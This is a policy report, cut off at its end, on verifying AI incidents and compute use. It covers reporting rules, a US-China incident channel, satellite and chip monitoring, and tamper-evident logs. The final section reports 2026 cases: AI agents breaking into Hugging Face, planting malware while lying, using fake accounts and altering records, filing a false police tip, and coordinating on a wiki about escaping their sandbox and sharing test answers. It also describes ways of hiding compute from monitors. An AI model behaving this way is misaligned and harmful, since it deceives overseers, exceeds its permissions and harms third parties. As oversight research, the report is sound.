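Every reporting duty in the study is limited to what the reporting party controls. A developer reports on its own model, a company that uses the model reports on its own use, and a public body reports on itself. No provision requires anyone to compare reports from different developers. If three companies each saw a few cases of the same failure, each might reasonably judge them too minor to report, and nobody would see the pattern. Europe's Ring of Five laboratories share weak detections of radioactivity to avoid this problem.

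Independent monitoring is rare in the same documents. Schwab and colleagues also counted 127 prohibitions, mostly on particular uses of AI. More than half specify no way to detect a breach, and by the study's percentages only about eight specify a monitor other than the party bound by the prohibition. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on its findings.

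The AI Office is the clearest exception to reliance on the developer's word. The AI Act allows it to supervise models on the market and impose fines, and it has arranged for outside specialists to help assess those models. It can question a report it receives, but if the developer doesn't report an incident, the office needs some other reason to investigate.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a Chinese-led survey published in November 2026, found similar gaps. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey recommends coordinated verification so that countries can check whether safety commitments are kept.

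### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. Both sides called the talks constructive, but the talks produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a new dialogue. Economic officials then discussed early warnings of AI threats at meetings in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

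The United States and China promised a communication channel for AI incidents at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one describes "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese one uses the term "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions any way to confirm a notice sent through the channel.

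The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel, what incidents would qualify for reporting, or what should happen after an alert. By contrast, the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents lists what a notice must contain.

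#### Two proposals

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have published two designs for such an arrangement. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose a voluntary channel that would carry only factual, technical information. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft of models and misuse by non-state groups. Civilian agencies would run it and use it routinely, so that it would work in an emergency.

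Existing hotlines between governments can be slow or go unanswered. One defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

The notification channel proposed by Elmgren and Koh has no procedure for confirming a notice. It excludes intelligence exchange and attribution (establishing who or what caused an incident), and it leaves clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels. These limits make the channel easier to accept, since neither side has to admit blame or open its systems. But in the first hours nobody may know whether an incident was deliberate, so the victim may not know which channel to use. Elmgren and Koh also concede that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped.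 China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but a government can pass on only the incidents that have been reported to it.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. The countries would use it to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and consult on and review incidents afterwards. The review comes closest to confirming a country's account, because experts from the receiving country could ask about gaps in the notice and compare it with their own evidence. The paper's summary does not mention access to the developer's records, so the reporting country could still choose what to show.

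#### What an unconfirmed notice is worth

The channel is meant partly to keep a government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned of this danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But a government that had attacked deliberately would also have reason to call the attack a malfunction.

Suppose that an AI agent shuts down part of a country's power grid, and its government thinks malfunction and attack equally likely. The country where the agent came from sends a notice of malfunction. If it would do so after 90 per cent of real malfunctions, and also as cover for 60 per cent of attacks, the probability of a malfunction rises from 50 per cent to only:

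0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent

Now suppose that the notice includes the agent's instructions and a list of its actions, and that these match the records of the grid operator. If an attacker could fake such a match only 10 per cent of the time, and an honest sender would still provide one 90 per cent of the time, the probability is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a notice is much more useful if it contains details the recipient can compare with its own evidence. A communication-only channel could carry those details without any inspection, if the sender was willing to supply them.

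### Incident databases built from the press

Several organisations collect AI incidents without waiting for official reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor's software searches the web for news stories about harm from AI and classifies them. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, filters and publishes submissions from the public. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event", whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

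These collections can include events that no developer has reported, and some of their stories come from victims or the police. But Wei and Heim point out that the databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the databases also overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss much slow or widely spread harm.

Totals from such databases are hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish three factors behind any such count, which can be written roughly as:

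recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets recorded

If AI use doubled while the recorded share stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22 per cent. If use and harm per use did not change, a rise in the recorded share from 10 to 15.5 per cent would produce the same increase. It is impossible to tell from the total alone which explanation is right.

An absence of news stories is also weak evidence that nothing happened. An air sampler has a known detection limit, but nobody knows how serious an AI incident must be before a journalist hears of it.

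An incident database is not always independent of the developer either. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. One of the twelve matching entries for 2025 drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users. Fifty newspapers repeating a company's announcement still provide only one account of the event. A story is independent evidence only if the journalist has talked to an affected party or seen records that the developer does not control.

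### Candour and checking

A serious argument for leaving some reports unchecked is that people who expect a fine have a reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim, who studied nine safety-critical industries, explain that a reporting system can aim to help people learn from mistakes or to hold someone responsible for them, but few systems do both well. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has at least eight voluntary programmes through which pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can report safety problems. India's 2025 AI guidelines follow similar reasoning in proposing a national incident database that carries no threat of penalty.

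People and companies that report their own AI incidents may choose which ones to disclose. A developer could report a harmless failure it had already fixed and leave out one that would delay a product. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, with an independent agency to investigate the most serious cases.

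Aviation supports the argument for unchecked reports less strongly than it first appears to. A crash is hard to hide, and independent investigators examine it whether or not the airline reports it. Several parties can report smaller events. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems received reports of 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added information to another 7 per cent filed by others.

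Voluntary reports are most useful for events that outsiders cannot see, such as a pilot's near miss or an AI agent that a developer stopped just in time. These reports would be difficult to check routinely, and the threat of punishment might end them altogether. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of their twenty jurisdictions, so for now outsiders learn of them mainly through voluntary disclosure. Once an agent has damaged somebody else's systems, the case is more like a crash, because the affected party has its own evidence. Comparing that evidence with the developer's report need not discourage anyone from reporting near misses in confidence.

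## Observing data centres from outside and inside, 2023 to 2026

An outsider who doubts a developer's account of an AI incident might look for physical evidence. The largest AI models are trained and run in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. A satellite can photograph these sites without anyone's permission, and researchers have used such images to estimate how much computing power they contain. Researchers have also designed ways to check what the chips are doing, but these require the operator's consent.

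### From cooling towers to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof indicates how much power the chips can draw. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied this principle for the research group Epoch AI. They studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

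The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone's buildings have few or no cooling towers, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips, which need far more power in the same space than ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones appear complete and have densely packed cooling units. Cottier and Bye calculated from the type, size and number of these units that the four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment.

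The photographs also show whether a building is running. In some of them, moving fans have coloured "ghosts" because a satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so each blade appears in several places. Water vapour above a cooling tower is another sign. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026.

Cameras cannot see how full the racks are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that they are 76 per cent full, the reported rate for the surrounding development area:

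286 × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts

Without the building that is not yet running, about 170 megawatts are left. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or roughly 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the other equipment. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. (That this equals the occupancy rate is a coincidence.)

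105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

Adding the older chips brings the total to about 81,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This fourfold range is similar to the spread of the French estimates for the ruthenium release of 2017. Assuming that the racks were full would alone raise the estimate from the same photographs to about 107,000.

Cottier and Bye also judged the result plausible because it would give Horinger about 11 per cent of the 910C chips sold by March 2026. But they had already used the sales estimates to choose the chips, so this check is only partly independent. The cooling towers are independent evidence of the site's power, but the estimate in H100-equivalents also relies on an occupancy rate and chip performance figures from Chinese sources, including Huawei itself. It therefore depends partly on what the monitored side has published.

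The estimate is still accurate enough to answer some questions. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, and no plausible error in the estimate would close that gap. The dates are also fairly precise. One building was unfinished on 12 May 2026 and running on 18 August, so its start date is known to within about three months.

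The result can also be compared with the threshold in California's reporting law, 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch AI puts Horinger's speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second in a low-precision format, which would be about half that in the more precise one that many training runs use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give 40 per cent as an example of how much of their top speed chips achieve in training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take:

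10²⁶ ÷ (0.8 × 10²⁰ × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds, or 36 days

The run would take 81 days at one end of the interval and three weeks at the other. The photographs therefore show that Huawei could carry out such a run there within three months. They do not show whether it has done so, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the roof looks the same in both cases.

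Estimates for a whole country are much less certain than those for one campus. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published figures for China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. They estimate more than 24 gigawatts across over 1,000 facilities, but their firm sells such estimates and has a commercial reason to stress the faults in other estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent layer of verification among several. It draws on Epoch AI's data centre project, so agreement between the two groups would not be a fully separate confirmation.

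### Heat, electricity and the grid

Infrared satellites can measure heat directly, but the free images are coarse. Each thermal pixel from the American Landsat satellites is about 100 metres across, roughly the size of a large building. Evaporative cooling also removes much of the heat as water vapour, so the roof may not get very hot. Removing all 42 megawatts of heat from Horinger's first building by evaporation would use about 1,500 tonnes of water a day. A water company would notice that, but a foreign observer would need access to its records.

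Electricity meters give a much better measurement. A utility knows a customer's consumption to within a few per cent, often minute by minute, but it normally shares this data only with the customer and its own government. Foreigners can see substations, power lines and backup generators, which indicate the most power a site could draw, not how much it is drawing.

Power consumption is also a poor guide to compute unless the observer knows the type of chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1,200 watts each. At that rate, Horinger's 170 megawatts would run about 140,000 H100s, more than the 81,000 H100-equivalents that Cottier and Bye calculated for Huawei's less efficient chips.

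A small site drawing six megawatts could easily escape notice. That is about as much power as 5,500 American homes use, and around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart also estimate that chips become about 1.6 times more energy-efficient each year. If that rate has held since they wrote in November 2024, new equipment with the same computing performance now needs only about 2.3 megawatts. They think a state could also hide the cooling for such a site.

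Training may also disturb the power grid. Thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so their demand can rise and fall in unison. Anyone with a suitable sensor can measure the grid's frequency at an ordinary wall socket, but the effect of one site is small. On the continental European grid, reserve power stations add 3,000 megawatts by the time the frequency has fallen by 0.2 hertz. If a site of Horinger's size suddenly switched off there, the frequency would change by only about:

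0.2 × 170 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.011 hertz

The frequency often drifts further than this in normal operation, and the reading would not show which site was responsible. A sensor on the site's own power line would show the pattern far more clearly, but installing one usually requires permission.

Researchers have used such patterns to distinguish types of AI work when nobody was trying to deceive them. An operator could hide prohibited work by imitating a permitted pattern. In Scher and Thiergart's example, training uses 40 per cent of the chips' capacity and serving users takes 20 per cent. The operator could slow training to 20 per cent to match, which would double the time it takes, but a determined government might accept that delay.

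### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips, because hidden data centres are hard to find, whereas fewer than 20 factories can make the most advanced AI chips. Outsiders can estimate production from company accounts, trade records and the supply of components, without entering a data centre.

The scarcest component is often high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip quickly. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and nine times as much compute per gigabyte. Huawei's output would then be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would rise only to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A conclusion about the two countries' relative strength can therefore hold even if the estimate of Huawei's memory supply is far too low.

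A national total is much less useful for finding a hidden cluster. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. About 6,600 of them, or 0.7 per cent, would match 5,000 H100s. A 10 per cent error in the estimate could therefore hide more than a dozen clusters of that size. To find such clusters, an inspector would need a register of individual chips and a way to check where each one is.

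### What an operator could let others check

The simplest method is to send inspectors, who could visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately if they agreed to it.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a question, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A delay can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. But if someone extracts the key, a different device can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that existing chips probably need better protection against tampering before this would work.

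Another method limits the connections between groups of chips. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte a second, enough for more than 100,000 words of text. Groups that train a model together must regularly exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of corrections might be 200 gigabytes and take more than two days to send. A training run needs many thousands of steps, so the limit would stop ordinary training across groups while still letting each group answer users. Training methods that exchange corrections less often would make the limit less effective.

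#### Records that nobody can change later

The most detailed proposal for checking the computing work itself is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The draft assumes that the two sides are rival states and that neither trusts the other's electronics.

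A network tap copies the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. For each block of traffic, it calculates a hash, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the data. Only the hashes leave the building, so the verifier learns nothing about the content. The operator keeps the original data and recalculates the hashes to check that the tap sends out nothing else.

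Later the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside the data centre, where each side has its own computer. Both computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the original calculation. If they agree, the verifier receives only the verdict. The operator commits to the record before knowing which parts the verifier will choose, so it cannot prepare a clean version afterwards.

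Random sampling works well against a large violation. If one calculation in 1,000 breaks the rules and the verifier checks 3,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

If only one in a million breaks the rules, the chance drops to about 0.3 per cent. A long training run consists of many calculations, so it is much easier to catch this way than a single harmful request.

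The hashes, like the signatures of the test-ban treaty stations, protect only what the instrument recorded. Chips behind an untapped cable leave no hashes, so Cankaya also requires guards, cable inspections, and sensors for hidden radio signals.

A failed check can also be ambiguous. An operator that cannot produce the data fails the check, but if the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the cause may be cheating or a technical fault. Cankaya suggests that both sides agree in advance how to investigate such cases, but does not specify the procedure. The system is still a design. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used.

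#### Auditing the total

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system closer to a financial audit. Each company would log every job on its chips and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much of its compute went into making models more capable. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

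For a very large company, 6 per cent is a lot of compute. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and 6 per cent of that is 68,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks by the same arithmetic as for Horinger. The audit could show that a company had moved most of its compute away from developing new models, but it could not rule out one hidden run of that size.

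Cankaya considers such totals insufficient against covert development by a state, and wants evidence of every individual calculation. The proposals differ partly because Dean and Larsen have companies in mind, which face legal penalties for false disclosures, while Cankaya assumes a government colluding with all its domestic companies.

### A training limit and an incident are different things to check

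A verifier can check a limit on training by adding up compute over weeks or months to see whether enough is unaccounted for to break the rule, but an investigator confirming an incident needs to know what one AI system did at a particular time. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network might need only eight chips, which would draw about 10 kilowatts, less than 1/17,000 of Horinger's power, and would probably have been running anyway.

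| Event | Change visible from outside the site | What an operator's consent could add |
|---|---|---|
| Covert training at a large new site | Buildings, cooling and power lines | Chip counts, and recalculation of samples |
| Covert training at an existing site | Little or none | Recalculation of samples |
| Theft of model weights | None | A record of outgoing data, if it crossed a tap |
| Loss of control of a model | Usually none | A record of the model's activity, on tapped servers |
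| Misuse by a customer | None | The request and the answer, if the verifier picks the right record |

Covert training is the only one of these events that necessarily leaves a large physical trace, and a state can shrink the trace by dividing the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Together they could complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month, or somewhat longer if the distance between them made them less efficient. A single site would need about 19 months.

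Stealing a model's weights requires only copying a file, which does not require any chip to run hotter. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each would fill one terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry in about 13 minutes. Over the slow link described above, copying would take more than 11 days, giving the operator time to notice. A thief could also avoid the network by removing a storage device, so physical security matters as well.

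When a developer loses control of a model, the model may keep running on the same chips. If it copies itself to rented servers elsewhere, those servers look like any other busy servers from outside. A power meter would detect a runaway model only if the model took over a great many idle chips.

Misuse is the hardest to detect from chip activity because the model and hardware are permitted and only the request is wrong. Scher and Thiergart note that measurements of chip activity look very similar whether a model is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. Cankaya's system could distinguish the two cases because it preserves the text.

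Random checks would probably miss a single incident, but an investigator who knew when it happened could narrow the search. If the hospital's logs showed that an attack began at 14.05, the verifier could ask for the records from around that time and use the hashes to check whether the operator had altered them since. This would work only if the tap was already in place, the operator had kept the data, and someone knew which data centre to ask. The time of the attack would have to come from the affected party's own systems, not from sensors at the data centre.

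### Whether rivals could see enough

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even soon, if they had the political will. Much of their case relies on giving inspectors access, which can often make up for technology that does not yet exist. They also expect interviews and protected whistleblowers to be effective. Cankaya adds that a state that wants to cheat in secret must evade every safeguard every time, because a single detection would expose it.

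All of this depends on the monitored state cooperating, but proposals for deterrence do not. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a situation they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states would sabotage a rival's project if it seemed about to give the rival overwhelming power. One objection is that a state can deter only what it can detect in time. Satellites and chip counts reveal how much compute a rival has, but not how capable its newest model is.

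机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on three unreleased models on 4 December 2026. The latest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities, against 179.4 for its strongest released model. Nobody could have detected that difference by observing the roof of a data centre. Defenders of deterrence can reply that government spies might learn such things, but a state that attacked because of a mistaken report could start a war. Cankaya cites the false assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

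Kaplan's article also casts doubt on compute as a measure of capability. He and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributed most of the recent gains to better algorithms. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

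Outside estimates of individual models can be well off. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that one series of Claude models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but he halved the figure after the disclosure. His earlier guess relied partly on assumptions about how efficiently the models ran and what they cost to serve. An estimate from cooling towers would not have corrected it, because the towers indicate a whole site's capacity rather than the compute one model used.

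backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news "really bad" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since a small unmonitored cluster might soon be dangerous. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5, released in June, had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods were about three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching its successors would take more.

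Even if Nesov is right, the amount of compute needed falls every year. Scher and Thiergart used an estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to a ninth of its size, and a single site with 5,000 H100s could finish it in about two months instead of 19. Limits on compute can therefore gain time, but verifiers would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller sites. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that laws should set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations instead. The objection is already convincing where a state has only outside evidence. Where inspectors are in place, the outcome depends more on how quickly the threshold falls.

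An agreement could limit capability directly, but this would require measurements from inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than its GPT-4.5 but scored 149 on Anthropic's index, against 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers do not pay for low loss.

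Both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will have access comparable to its internal risk teams', and will report incidents as well as check how the company uses its compute. This could give outsiders evidence that satellites cannot, though the company would still control how much of it they could publish. METR, an evaluation group, was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know what kind of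 evidence is missing but cannot check it.

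## AI incidents seen from outside in 2026

An AI agent that acts on someone else's computer usually leaves a record there that the agent's developer does not control, such as a login, an edited page or a submitted form. Several such records became public in 2026.

| Incident | Dates | First to notice, outside the body running the agent | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Hugging Face, 16 July |
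| Malicious code in a UK government test | July | A bystander on GitHub | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August |
| Messages on a German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | A moderator, who treated them as spam | Independent researchers, 4 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Nobody known; the tip ended up as spam | Anthropic, 9 October |

The OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian government statistics service in June is another such case, but any traces would be in the service's own access logs. Volunteers cannot search those logs as they can a public wiki.

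### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company's monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security signals, had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events and informed law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible.

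The staff first tried to use commercial models for the analysis, but these blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender's questions from an attacker's. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers. This also meant the investigation did not depend on any company whose model might have carried out the attack.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August explains how the two companies found the connection. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security staff to strange activity on its research network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the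 attack. Its investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

The matching credentials alone would not have settled the question, because the agents had collected some that were already exposed on the internet, and two unrelated intruders could have picked up the same ones. The server name and the storage account are much harder to explain as coincidence.

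OpenAI announced its involvement in the breach of Hugging Face's systems on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

#### What the outside evidence added

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. The August report shows that this account was incomplete, because the alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's internal systems that had played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had not already published its disclosure, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise that another company was affected.

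OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that an internal team had noticed earlier signs. In late May the team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June another alert led staff to a cybersecurity test that was still running, and they advised that it did not need to stop. Outsiders learned of these warnings only because OpenAI disclosed them.

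Hugging Face later published a longer timeline. According to an excerpt from Hugging Face, it covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which investigators recovered from the agent's logs on a service for running code. The dates fit OpenAI's account, but OpenAI contributed to this timeline (Fortune, 2026), so the two documents are not fully independent.

The disclosure of 16 July is a better test because Hugging Face wrote it before either company knew of the connection. It described a malicious dataset, thousands of automated actions and access to several groups of servers, and OpenAI's report confirms all three. OpenAI's records also showed that the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, a fact Hugging Face had not mentioned on 16 July. Each company therefore had evidence that the other lacked or had not published.

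OpenAI also let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. In six days on site, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face could hardly have counted the agents from its logs, since many shared tools and accounts. But the review covered only 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI redacted some important information, and METR (2026) says that checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the review's scope.

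*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who objected that such reviewers depend on the company for future access and have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR and Redwood Research defend the arrangement as a way to bring in independent researchers early, while the company is still investigating. The review is more informative than a company statement with no outside access, but Hugging Face's logs are stronger evidence that the intrusion happened, because OpenAI had no say in whether Hugging Face collected or published them.

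### A bystander and a false tip

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Constantin reports in *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware* (2026) that the agent created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept the change. When a bystander flagged the code as malicious, the agent denied it and altered the record of its changes to make them look harmless. It also posted a supporting comment from a second account.

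The bystander could judge the code without knowing that an AI had written it, because anyone may inspect a proposed change to a public software project. But the agent tried to rewrite the record, which shows that public records are not always reliable. Someone who had saved the earlier version would have had much better evidence than someone who looked a week later.

The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and said it had caused no harm. According to the law firm Steptoe, the institute's report also describes agents using a public GitHub repository as a shared message board. An outsider who correctly identified the model involved might still have blamed the wrong organisation, because Anthropic had developed it but the British government was running it.

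The false tip to the Philadelphia police was harder to recognise. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted it to a police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had a complete record of the tip as soon as it was sent, but a false tip from an AI looks much like one from a person, so they depended on Anthropic to learn that an AI had sent it.

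### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports about 20 edits there in the previous decade. On 24 May 2026, AI agents began posting links on the site. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the later dates. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped abruptly on 22 June. They made a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July.

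At its usual rate, the wiki received one edit every six months. During the busiest week it received:

13,000 ÷ (7 × 24 × 60) ≈ 1.3 edits a minute

The edit rate on dormant wikis rose to roughly 340,000 times normal, a much larger increase than the hundredfold rise in radiation around Gävle in 1986, but no one was measuring it.

Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August. They had been searching the web for unauthorised agents since the Hugging Face intrusion, and used another AI model to suggest kinds of site where agents might write to one another. The moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers recovered about 18,000 messages posted under 3,700 names from the wiki's edit history, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents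 had used the site to share test answers and advice on avoiding restrictions.

Seetharaman and Satter published the findings on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Their sources said that OpenAI officials had known of the episode for weeks and kept it quiet. Nolan reports that the agents stopped after visitors arrived from web addresses associated with OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the activity and ended it. If they were right, someone at OpenAI knew more than two months before the public did. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the episode.

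On 28 July, while still reviewing the Hugging Face intrusion, the company said it had found no other activity as severe or on the same scale. The wiki messages do not disprove this, since writing on an open wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers, but they show how much such a statement can leave out. After the intrusion, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and according to one of them, it refused to answer.

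On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour and promised to publish its own. It also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Two days later, the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI filed the report before September, a regulator knew about the episode while the public did not. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Office to use its powers rather than rely on companies' own reports.

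As of 9 September, OpenAI had not contacted Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki. By then, the site's operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents.

### How much outsiders could count

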